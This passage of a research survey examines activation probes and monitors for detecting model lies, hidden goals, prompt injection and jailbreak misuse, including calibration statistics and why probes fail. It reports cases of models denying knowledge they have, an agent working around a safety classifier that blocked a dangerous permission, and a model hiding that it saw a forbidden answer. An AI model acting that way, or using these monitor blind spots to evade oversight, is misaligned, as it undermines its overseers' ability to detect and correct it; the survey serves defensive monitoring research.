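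A different shortcut shows up when models falsely deny knowing something. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models wrote, includes cases where a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these cases. A probe from a middle layer ranked the lies well, but it detected none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

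Al Zami and colleagues also tried directions from role-play with deceptive and honest characters. These mostly followed the wording of a reply. Of Llama's 139 lies in this part, 125 were denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply contained a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. They then compared lies and honest denials with identical wording. Most role-play directions did no better than random ones. A direction built from questions the model could or could not answer separated the lies from the honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third. Across the benchmark, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model when the threshold flagged 1% of honest answers from the same dataset.

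Cooney and colleagues tested models that they had fine-tuned to keep a secret, such as knowing the user's gender. They checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models knew the truth while denying it. Probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52, barely above chance, on the fine-tuned models' lies. The probes also did poorly when a prompt gave an unmodified model the same secret, so fine-tuning wasn't the only cause.

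### A large and varied training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that staged examples can work. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. The context always established the truth, so labeling the transcripts did not require guessing what a model believed. Most transcripts were artificial. For example, a model answers a question and then says, truthfully or falsely, whether the answer was accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained both linear probes and larger probes that combine many tokens and layers.

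One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests comes close to natural deception. It uses models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive topics, though they can also answer truthfully. The researchers did not train the models to make false statements for the experiment. On 90 questions about these topics, all four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which makes the task easier than monitoring every answer.

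The probes also did well on most of the models with hidden goals, including some that Cooney and colleagues built. For five of eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. But comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to admitting or denying a lie worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the largest type of probe. On sabotage by agents, accuracy was still rising at about 153,000 training examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that false positives may be a problem in deployment.

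These results show that the failures of narrow probes can be fixed by training on a very large, varied set of easily labelled falsehoods. This is harder for a state that people cannot yet produce or label at will.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, faced a milder version of that problem. They put agents under pressure in simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and compared the agents' reports with what had happened. False reports were common enough to train on, but there were too few cases of concealment and evasion, so they added synthetic dialogues. The probe for false reports had an AUROC of 0.979 on real agent runs. It detected 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 5%. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so each one changes the detection rate by almost three percentage points.

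When staged data can supply the probe's direction, a handful of real cases may be more useful for testing the probe than for training it. If a probe detects all of ten independent real cases held out from training, its detection rate on similar cases is at least 74% with 95% confidence. If it detects all of only three such cases, the lower bound is 37%.

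## Activation monitors at a fixed alarm threshold

An operator has to choose a monitor's alarm threshold before knowing which cases are dangerous. Many papers skip this step and report either AUROC or the detection rate at whatever threshold flags 1% of the harmless test cases. Results often look worse when researchers fix the threshold in advance.

### High-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. All the training data was synthetic. GPT-4o generated situations and then wrote user requests for them in varied tones, lengths and languages. The first examples relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so the researchers filtered out examples dominated by those words.

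The probes transferred well to six other datasets, including medical dialogues and requests written to provoke harmful answers, with a mean AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false-positive rate per interaction, however, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where each false alarm affects a user. Real traffic may also be harder to classify, because they discarded test cases that GPT-4o rated ambiguous.

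Single words caused some errors. The best probe rated a question about taking a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when "emergency" was removed. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the monitor would run improved the probes considerably.

The probe needed about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor. This makes it attractive to combine them in a cascade, where the probe scores every interaction and a language model checks selected ones. McKenzie and colleagues selected the interactions whose probe scores were closest to the median and averaged the two monitors' scores for them. A cascade that used a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters on 40% of interactions performed as well as that model alone on all of them. No cascade beat the best language-model monitor.

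Selecting cases near the median probe score makes sense when half of all cases are high-stakes, as in these tests. If only one case in 1,000 were high-stakes, the cases near the median would almost all be harmless. The cascade would send those to the more compute-intensive monitor and leave the most suspicious cases with only the probe's score. A cascade for a rare state should instead send the highest-scoring cases to that monitor.

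### Thresholds fixed before the test

Gao audited activation monitors in four settings. In each setting, Gao used one set of harmless cases to choose thresholds, aiming to keep the false-positive rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and then kept those thresholds fixed for the test. The table shows monitors that combine activations with predictions from the text, with test-set false-positive rates in brackets.

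| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection at the 5% setting | Detection at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | the request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR | the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | the agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

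Activations clearly helped in the first setting, which uses data from McKenzie and colleagues' study, and in LASR. At the 5% alarm threshold, combining activations with text raised the share of cases detected from 38% to 64% in the first setting and from 61% to 72% in LASR.

The 64% detection rate is partly due to a cautious threshold, which flagged only 0.7% of harmless test cases when 5% would have been acceptable. Caution explains less of the shortfall in LASR. Dropping the 95% confidence requirement raised the activation monitor's detection rate there only from 72% to 75%, so the main limit was the overlap between the two groups' scores. The LASR test set shared 207 of its 969 requests with the training data, but detection was still 71% on the other 762.

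AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads through a tool. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and the monitor read its activations after the planted text arrived but before the agent acted. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor's score crossed the threshold on any attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if the score crossed it on any attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

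One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. Of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, it detected none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting. It detected so few despite the high AUROC partly because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while the threshold has to be above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every case.

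Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token of the request, detected two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting and 20 at the 10% setting. But at the 10% setting, which was meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10%, it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). The combined monitor raised 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The rate was probably higher than intended because the user tasks differed between the two sets. The text monitor's rate also reached 20.0%, so the problem was not specific to activation monitors.

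The AgentDojo result is too limited to generalise from. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 positive cases, and it had only 38, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient. Zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The ten attempts represent a system that may retry a task, rather than one that runs it once. When Gao analysed each of the ten runs separately, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 0% to 96%. The audit also covered only one type of attack and one layer of one small model in this setting, and Gao does not argue that activation monitors fail in general.

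Training a monitor for the range of thresholds it will use can improve detection at those thresholds, even if its AUROC falls. In an exploratory LASR experiment, an objective that considered only false-positive rates up to 10% lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so the method is not yet dependable.

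Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from the text it has processed, so an ideal monitor could learn from that text anything the activations reveal about the outcome. Such a monitor might have to simulate the whole model, so reading the activations can still be far more practical. On AgentDojo, however, adding activations to the text features and to forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model brought no measurable benefit.

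### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score m independent harmless cases and use the highest score. The false-alarm rate is then above 5% only if all m cases come from the 95% of harmless cases with the lowest scores. The probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 59, the minimum mentioned earlier for certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in 10,000, the condition 0.9999ᵐ ≤ 0.05 gives 29,956 cases. The number of cases required is roughly three divided by the desired rate.

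With the minimum number of cases, the threshold is usually stricter than necessary. A threshold set at the highest of 59 harmless scores has an average false-positive rate of one in 60, or 1.7%. If harmless and dangerous cases have Gaussian scores with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.91, a threshold with a false-positive rate of exactly 5% would detect 60% of dangerous cases, but one with a rate of 1.7% would detect 41%.

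More harmless calibration cases allow a lower threshold at the same confidence. With 93 cases, the second-highest score can serve as the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao had 69 cases for Models Under Pressure and had to use the highest score, but had 372 for LASR and could use the twelfth-highest. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 cases, too few even for a 10% false-alarm rate, which requires 29. Gao therefore set no threshold for that dataset, although the monitor ranked its cases fairly well.

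The cases must also be independent draws from the population on which the monitor will be used. The ST-WebAgentBench test set contained 2,237 scores, but the harmless runs came from only 28 task templates, and runs of the same template are similar. Similarly, 30,000 requests from 300 customers could provide little more information than a few hundred independent ones. Drawing one request from each of 30,000 customers would be much safer. Even then, the certificate no longer applies if the traffic or the model changes.

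The certificate also does not hold for every group of users. On AgentDojo at the 5% setting, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. A company that used Slack for everything would have had a much higher false-alarm rate than the average.

Finding harmless cases is easier for a rare state than for a common one. If a state occurs in one request in a million, a random sample of 30,000 requests has a 97% chance of containing no real cases, so nobody has to label it. If misuse occurs in one request in 1,000, a sample of the same size contains about 30 real cases, probably with some of the highest scores. A threshold set at the highest score would then miss most of the misuse, so people first have to review the top scores and remove the real cases.

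Schirmer and colleagues compare this high-confidence approach with a weaker guarantee, which only requires the false-positive rate to be within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. The condition is

(false alarms among the calibration cases + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ desired rate.

This takes at least 19 harmless cases for a rate of 5% and 9,999 for a rate of one in 10,000, about a third of the earlier numbers. However, a particular threshold's false-positive rate can easily exceed the limit. A threshold set at the highest of 19 scores has a 38% chance of a true false-positive rate above 5%.

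Schirmer and colleagues applied both methods to a model's outputs as they were generated, and both kept false alarms within their limits. The scores came from separate verifier models instead of activations, but the calibration works the same way for any score. On mathematics problems, the alarms came about halfway through incorrect solutions, earlier than with more elaborate statistical tests.

The share of bad outputs that the monitors caught depended on the score they used. A verifier trained for the task detected nearly all harmful texts in one dataset, while a general safety classifier detected fewer than 80% in another. For mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which require almost no extra computation. With false alarms limited to 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50%.

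### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* evaluates such probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

The table compares two linear probes, the probe selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor. One linear probe pools tokens by averaging over the whole prompt, and the other by taking the highest exponential moving average. All rates are per prompt.

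| Test set | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
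| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Pooling made a large difference on the very long prompts, most of which were close to a million tokens. The mean probe missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

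The selected probe processes each token with a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. It did well on long prompts although it was trained only on short ones. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but made training 22 times as expensive.

No monitor was best on every test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks spread over several turns or rewritten as stories, but it raised roughly twice as many false alarms on harmless security questions. A false-positive rate of 0.7% is also too high for a probe to block ordinary requests on its own, because if one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

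In Google's cascade, the probe classifies a case alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the rest. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using Flash for every case, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the reduction in error is less certain than the cost saving. These results come from test sets rather than live traffic, and the probes examined only users' inputs, not Gemini's answers.

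### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports alarm rates on live traffic for a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer throughout each exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

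Anthropic ran this system on production traffic during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which the verdicts do not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The 0.05% includes any real misuse, so it is not exactly a false-positive rate, but most of the flagged queries would be false alarms if misuse is much rarer than one query in 2,000.

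For the Gaussian scores with an AUROC of 0.91, a probe that acted alone and flagged only 0.05% of harmless cases would detect 8% of dangerous ones. If it could instead pass 5.5% of harmless cases to a second stage, it would also pass on 62% of dangerous ones. The second stage cannot recover the other 38%, so the first threshold limits the detection rate of the whole cascade.

Anthropic's probe is much better than this example. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version of it on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract dangerous information, at a threshold where it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, slightly more than with the Haiku classifier. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

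Part of the improvement came from how Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly, so an ordinary training objective would push the probe to give high scores from the start. They instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the points where the scores were highest. Training then penalizes a low score on a harmless opening very little, but penalizes a confident false alarm heavily.

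The probe and the text classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers. People paid to attack the full system found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours, and no single technique worked on all eight target questions. An earlier cascade of two text classifiers used about eight times as much compute and appeared less robust, but it refused slightly fewer production queries, 0.036% compared with 0.05% for the system with the probe.

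Anthropic has since extended this approach to cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in February that probes would monitor Claude Opus 4.6 for such misuse in real time. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists three categories that its probes look for:

- prohibited uses that are almost never legitimate, such as developing computer worms
- high-risk uses with some legitimate purposes, such as writing exploits
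- uses that are often legitimate but could cause harm, such as finding vulnerabilities

The probes blocked nothing in Mythos Preview because only vetted partners had access and many of them needed these abilities for defence. Anthropic planned to block the first category, and much of the second, in models for general release.

Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin" for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a general-release model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It does not specify whether these classifiers read activations or text. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, that model's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. For this kind of danger, developers evidently accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

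### Rare states of the model itself

These production monitors look for misuse by people, and examples of that are plentiful. Experts can write a request for malware and know its correct label, and paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's system. Examples of hidden misconduct by a model are much harder to collect. McKenzie and colleagues leave probes for states such as scheming to future work.

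Anthropic found cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, a monitor that flagged 0.05% of transcripts would raise 500 alarms for each cover-up. If the probe stage passed 5.5% of transcripts to a second monitor, that monitor would have to examine 55,000 transcripts to find one cover-up.

A large developer could certify a false-alarm rate of one in a million by collecting about three million independent harmless transcripts. Measuring the detection rate is harder. Anthropic examined the activations in two transcripts with cover-ups. Even if a probe detected both, and they were independent examples of the cover-ups it would be used to detect, its detection rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence.

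It is also unclear which internal states should count as positive. In one episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script, and the model planned a workaround. Features related to secrecy and evasion were active, but the tool that translates activations into sentences suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, not that it believed this was wrong.

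The timing was more informative in a case where the model accidentally found an answer it was not supposed to see. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, but features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model then hid what had happened. Using these features as an alarm would require knowing how strongly they activate in millions of transcripts where nothing is wrong, including those where a model discusses cheating or helps someone investigate it.

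## Do the observed failures match the theory?

Recovery thresholds can explain a monitor's misses only if real layers operate near those thresholds and roughly meet the theory's assumptions. The width d of an open model is public, but nobody can directly count the active features (k) or the stored features (m) because the true dictionary is unknown.

### How many features are active

The usual proxy for k is L0, the average number of directions that an SAE activates per token. L0 depends on how the SAE was trained. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), SAEs with 4,096 directions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B had L0 values from 19 to 626. The squared error fell from 3.34 at the sparsest setting to 0.12 at the densest, so reconstruction error alone is no basis for choosing a particular value.

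Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a better measure. One candidate divides the sum of all strengths in a sparse code by the largest strength, which gives k if k features are equally active. On artificial data, it tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off, while counting nonzero entries overestimated it. A closely related measure gave values in the reliable range for the token embeddings of several small models. This is weak evidence about the middle layers of a large model, where k may be in the hundreds.

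*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) provides the best current estimate. It starts with a toy model in which 11 of 50 features are active on average. An SAE limited to five active directions mixed correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Training therefore rewards the wrong directions when L0 is too low. Mixed directions also overlap more with one another, and in the toy model the average overlap was lowest when L0 equalled the true number of active features.

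For SAEs with 32,768 directions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose steeply once L0 dropped below about 200. Classifiers built from a few SAE directions also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

The estimate is rough. In one Gemma layer the overlap hardly changed over a long range above 200, and for another type of SAE the minimum was at 250 to 300. The estimate also leaves out any features that the SAE, with its 32,768 directions, never learned. If a feature's base rate were proportional to one over its rank, capped at 100%, the features ranked between 32,768 and a million would add about 80 to the 200.

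### How many features are stored

An SAE's width is also a choice. For a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes SAEs with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 directions, each width at several values of L0. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live directions but none for many London boroughs, which suggests that m is even larger. But large SAEs also split common features into variants, so counting live directions can overstate m. Peng and colleagues say the true number is unknown and probably very large.

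*Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes an effective number of features instead. It computes each SAE direction's share pᵢ of the total strength over many inputs, and then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If all directions have equal shares, F is the number of directions. Rare features hardly affect it. For example, if 1,000 common features account for 99% of the total strength and a million rare ones share the remaining 1%, F is about 1,130. F describes how the layer divides its capacity, but an l1 decoder has to choose among all 1,001,000 features.

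### Three layers compared with the curve

Tyagi and Heimersheim used an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with 16,384 directions and an L0 of 408, and one for Llama-3.3-70B with an L0 of 121. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives widths of 3,584 for the 9B model and 2,304 for the 2B model. Llama-3.3-70B has a width of 8,192. The thresholds in the table are original calculations from the Donoho–Tanner curve for non-negative strengths, assuming no noise.

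| Model | d | Estimate of k | Threshold if m is the SAE's width | Threshold if m = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 408 | 1,220 | 357 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | about 200 | 490 | 212 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8,192 | 121 | width not published | 960 |

Gemma-2-9B would be far below the threshold with 16,384 stored features and above it with about a million, crossing it at m ≈ 520,000. Allowing strengths of either sign lowers the two thresholds to about 905 and 316 but does not change the result.

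However, the case for "above" combines the L0 of a narrow SAE with the size of a wide one. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compared SAEs of every width in the same layer, each with an L0 of about 60. At that L0, the SAE with a million directions is well below the threshold. Gemma-2-9B is above it only if the layer really stores a million features and activates 408 of them at once.

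Gemma-2-2B could be just below the threshold, where the decoder greatly amplifies noise. Llama-3.3-70B would be below its threshold even if it stored a billion features, which would put the threshold at about 380. But the figure of 121 active features could be too low, because many SAEs are too sparse.

The limits on linear readouts are less sensitive to m. By the earlier bound, linear readouts with thresholds cannot read every feature correctly on every input once k exceeds roughly √d, which is between 48 and 91 for these layers. All three estimates of k are higher than that. The bound does not rule out a useful probe for a single feature. If all active features were equally strong, a probe along the feature's true direction in Gemma-2-9B with k = 408 would detect 74% of cases at a per-token FPR of 1%, and 4% at an FPR of one in a million.

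All these comparisons treat a feature as either active or inactive. If many features are weakly active, no single count k of active features suits every decoder, because weak features add little interference to a probe's reading but count in full towards the noiseless l1 threshold.

### Correlated features

The theory also assumes that which features are active is independent of their directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when real text determines which features occur together. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. A small network compressed each input and reconstructed it with a ReLU, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

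The network placed words that often appear together in similar directions, so that each helped to reconstruct the others. For example, the network could barely reconstruct the word "Beatles" when it was presented alone, but explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative offset before the ReLU suppressed most false readings in passages about similar subjects.

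Weight decay encourages this arrangement. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length 1 requires squared weights that sum to about 10,000, while storing only the 800 strongest co-occurrence patterns requires a sum of 800. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach that level.

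If a language model stored concealment the way this network stored "Beatles", a monitor would detect it in familiar contexts and miss it in others. More active features would then sometimes make detection easier, contrary to what the recovery threshold implies. Correlation can also cause false alarms. If ten features each overlap with the concealment direction by 0.1, and a harmless discussion of security activates them all, they raise the monitor's reading by 1, as much as concealment itself would. Ten features with random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically shift the reading by about 0.05.

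The experiment used word lists and a small autoencoder, so it doesn't establish how much of a language model's interference is of this kind. But Prieto and colleagues do reproduce clusters of related features and a circular arrangement of the months of the year, two patterns that other researchers had seen in language models.

### Features that are not single directions

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save room, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. For example, the days of the week may lie on a circle because the model uses their order, and treating them as seven separate directions discards that relationship.

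Arranging the days of the week on a circle leaves a monitor with a smaller margin for error. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a readout along Tuesday's direction returns 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of 0.19 on each side, compared with 0.5 for a feature whose direction is orthogonal to the others. Interference that would be harmless with the larger margin can therefore cause errors.

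Some circles and maps arise without superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say where one city lies relative to another, and found that it stored each city's two coordinates. Linear probes for these coordinates explained 98% of the variance on held-out cities. No two features needed to overlap. Such quantities pose no special difficulty for compressed sensing, but they add to k because they are active on every input to which they apply.

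Some behaviours may also involve many directions. Ivanov and colleagues cite a finding that inducing refusals in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B meant switching off 2,538 SAE directions, and that backup features became active when others were suppressed. A monitor that reads only one of these directions could miss the behaviour when another is active instead.

### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

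If activations were exact sparse sums, a good dictionary and a good decoder should reconstruct them almost perfectly. Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error. Depending on the SAE, this map explained between 15% and 72% of the error, and often about half. The linearly predictable part shrinks as SAEs get wider, which suggests that it contains features the SAE has not yet learned.

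The nonlinear part of the error, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, at a fixed L0, as the number of directions grew from 16,384 to about a million. New SAEs trained on this part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear part, and the directions they found were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the model uses the information in the nonlinear part.

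Engels and colleagues also replaced the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a per-input decoder related to matching pursuit. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so an inadequate encoder is not its main cause. Wrong directions could be, because an SAE that represents one feature by switching between several wrong directions makes nonlinear errors even if the activation is a plain sum of features.

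Another of their tests favours the linear picture. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are either off or on at fixed strengths, its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths of the active features. A linear readout should then be able to predict the squared length, and it did so almost perfectly for full activations but less well for the nonlinear error.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text only. Their error on such text was smaller and more purely nonlinear than that of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, whose error still contained linear structure. At least part of the unexplained variance in a specialised field therefore comes from features that a general SAE had room for but did not learn.

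The unexplained part is a minor problem for a probe if it acts only as noise. In the Gemma-2-9B example, if 10% of the variance were unexplained and spread evenly over all dimensions, the standard deviation of the reading would rise from 0.34 to 0.36. The same noise would do more harm to an l1 decoder close to its threshold. The unexplained part would matter most if it contained the dangerous state.

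### The reply from universality

Defenders of the threshold can reply that the curve can hold for non-Gaussian dictionaries, as Donoho and Tanner's experiments and later proofs showed. Borobia and colleagues' comparison offers some support, since linear failure became guaranteed at only a somewhat smaller k for the published dictionaries they tested than for random directions.

Universality, however, concerns only the matrix, and Prieto and colleagues give a reason why training would make the directions depend on which features are active together. A dictionary could look random in a table of all pairwise overlaps and still have large overlaps among the 400 features active in a conversation about malware. Experiments also offer little support for the curve at a d/m of 0.003, the value for Gemma-2-9B with a million features. The curve is a reasonable first estimate for typical text, but it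 has much weaker support for the combinations of features in which a dangerous state occurs.

### Causes of the reported failures

The table lists each failure from the earlier sections with the cause that the evidence best supports. The third column shows whether the recovery threshold predicts the failure, and the last column shows whether the failure could occur if every feature had its own dimension.

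| Failure | Best-supported cause | Predicted by the threshold? | Possible without superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE returns wrong strengths for opposite pairs and triangles (Cui and colleagues) | Too many active features for the geometry | Yes | No |
| Linear probe reaches 83% on new feature combinations where FISTA reaches 97% (Barin-Pacela and colleagues) | Linear interference | No | No |
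| SAEs fail on the same task with 5,000 features (Barin-Pacela and colleagues) | Unlearned directions, perhaps from too few examples | No | Yes |
| SAE has no direction for rare concepts (Templeton and colleagues) | Unlearned directions | No | Yes |
| General direction stays silent on a special case (Peng and colleagues) | Directions merged to save active places | No | Yes |
| Spam and honesty probes gain from more data when positives are few (Tyagi and Heimersheim) | Too few examples | No | Yes |
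| Deception probes miss sycophantic lies (Ying and colleagues) | Training data too narrow | No | Yes |
| Deception probes flag actors and translators (Gupta and colleagues) | Probably training data too narrow | No | Yes |
| Probe detects 43% of high-stakes requests at a 1% FPR (McKenzie and colleagues) | Unresolved; telltale words explain some errors | Unknown | Yes |
| False alarms on 20% of AgentDojo cases at a 10% setting (Gao) | Poor calibration after a change of tasks | No | Yes |
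| Averaging probe misses 99% of attacks in very long prompts (Google) | Unsuitable pooling | No | Yes |

Only the first failure is the kind the recovery threshold describes, and it occurred in a small artificial model. In the second, FISTA succeeded on the same activations, so k was well below the threshold. The second failure was caused by the weaker limit on linear readouts.

Most of the other failures would remain even if features did not overlap. A probe trained on role-play lies would still learn to detect role-play, and a threshold set on one group of tasks would still be wrong for another. Superposition can make these problems worse, for example by adding interference to an average taken over only a few positive examples.

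Better training often fixed the failure, which is the strongest argument against the threshold as a general explanation. Ying and colleagues' probe for all types of lie worked on the sycophantic lies that narrower probes had missed, with the same model and the same kind of readout. If too many features had been active for recovery, more varied training data could not have helped. This argument does not extend to the high-stakes requests, because nobody has shown that a better decoder of the same activations would catch the missed cases. Interference, weak representation, and disagreement about which requests count as high-stakes could all contribute to those misses.

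Unlike the failures in these examples, failure above a threshold should affect common features as much as rare ones, get worse on tokens with many active features, and persist however many examples the probe trains on. Few published evaluations report how errors vary with the number of active features, so some failures attributed to other causes could be threshold failures.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

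Researchers could test the theory directly by planting a feature of known strength and measuring how often each decoder misses it as k changes. They could add a random direction at strength 1 to some of a model's activations, and vary k by adding or removing other SAE directions on the same tokens. Using the same tokens matters because text that activates many features may also differ in subject or length. The table gives original predictions for d = 3,584, with equally strong features and no noise. The probe's per-token false-positive rate is 0.1%, which a test with tens of thousands of tokens could measure.

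| Active features k | Probe along the true direction detects | l1 minimisation, m = 16,384 | l1 minimisation, m = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | succeeds | succeeds |
| 200 | 87% | succeeds | succeeds |
| 400 | 46% | succeeds | fails |
| 800 | 17% | succeeds | fails |
| 1,600 | 6% | fails | fails |

Other causes would produce different patterns of failure. If an SAE misses the feature because it never learned the direction, the miss rate should be high at every k, and supplying the true direction should fix it. A probe trained on too few examples should improve with more positives at the same k. Poor calibration would leave the AUROC unchanged but shift the false-positive rate on new text. If the interference is mostly the helpful kind Prieto and colleagues describe, adding related features should raise the detection rate, and adding unrelated ones should lower it.

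Adding a vector from outside tests only the decoder. The model has not learned to store the vector, so the experiment would not show whether training protects important features from interference, for instance by giving them larger strengths or less crowded directions. Fine-tuning a model to track a hidden fact would test for such protection too, but researchers would have to measure the strength of the resulting feature instead of choosing it.

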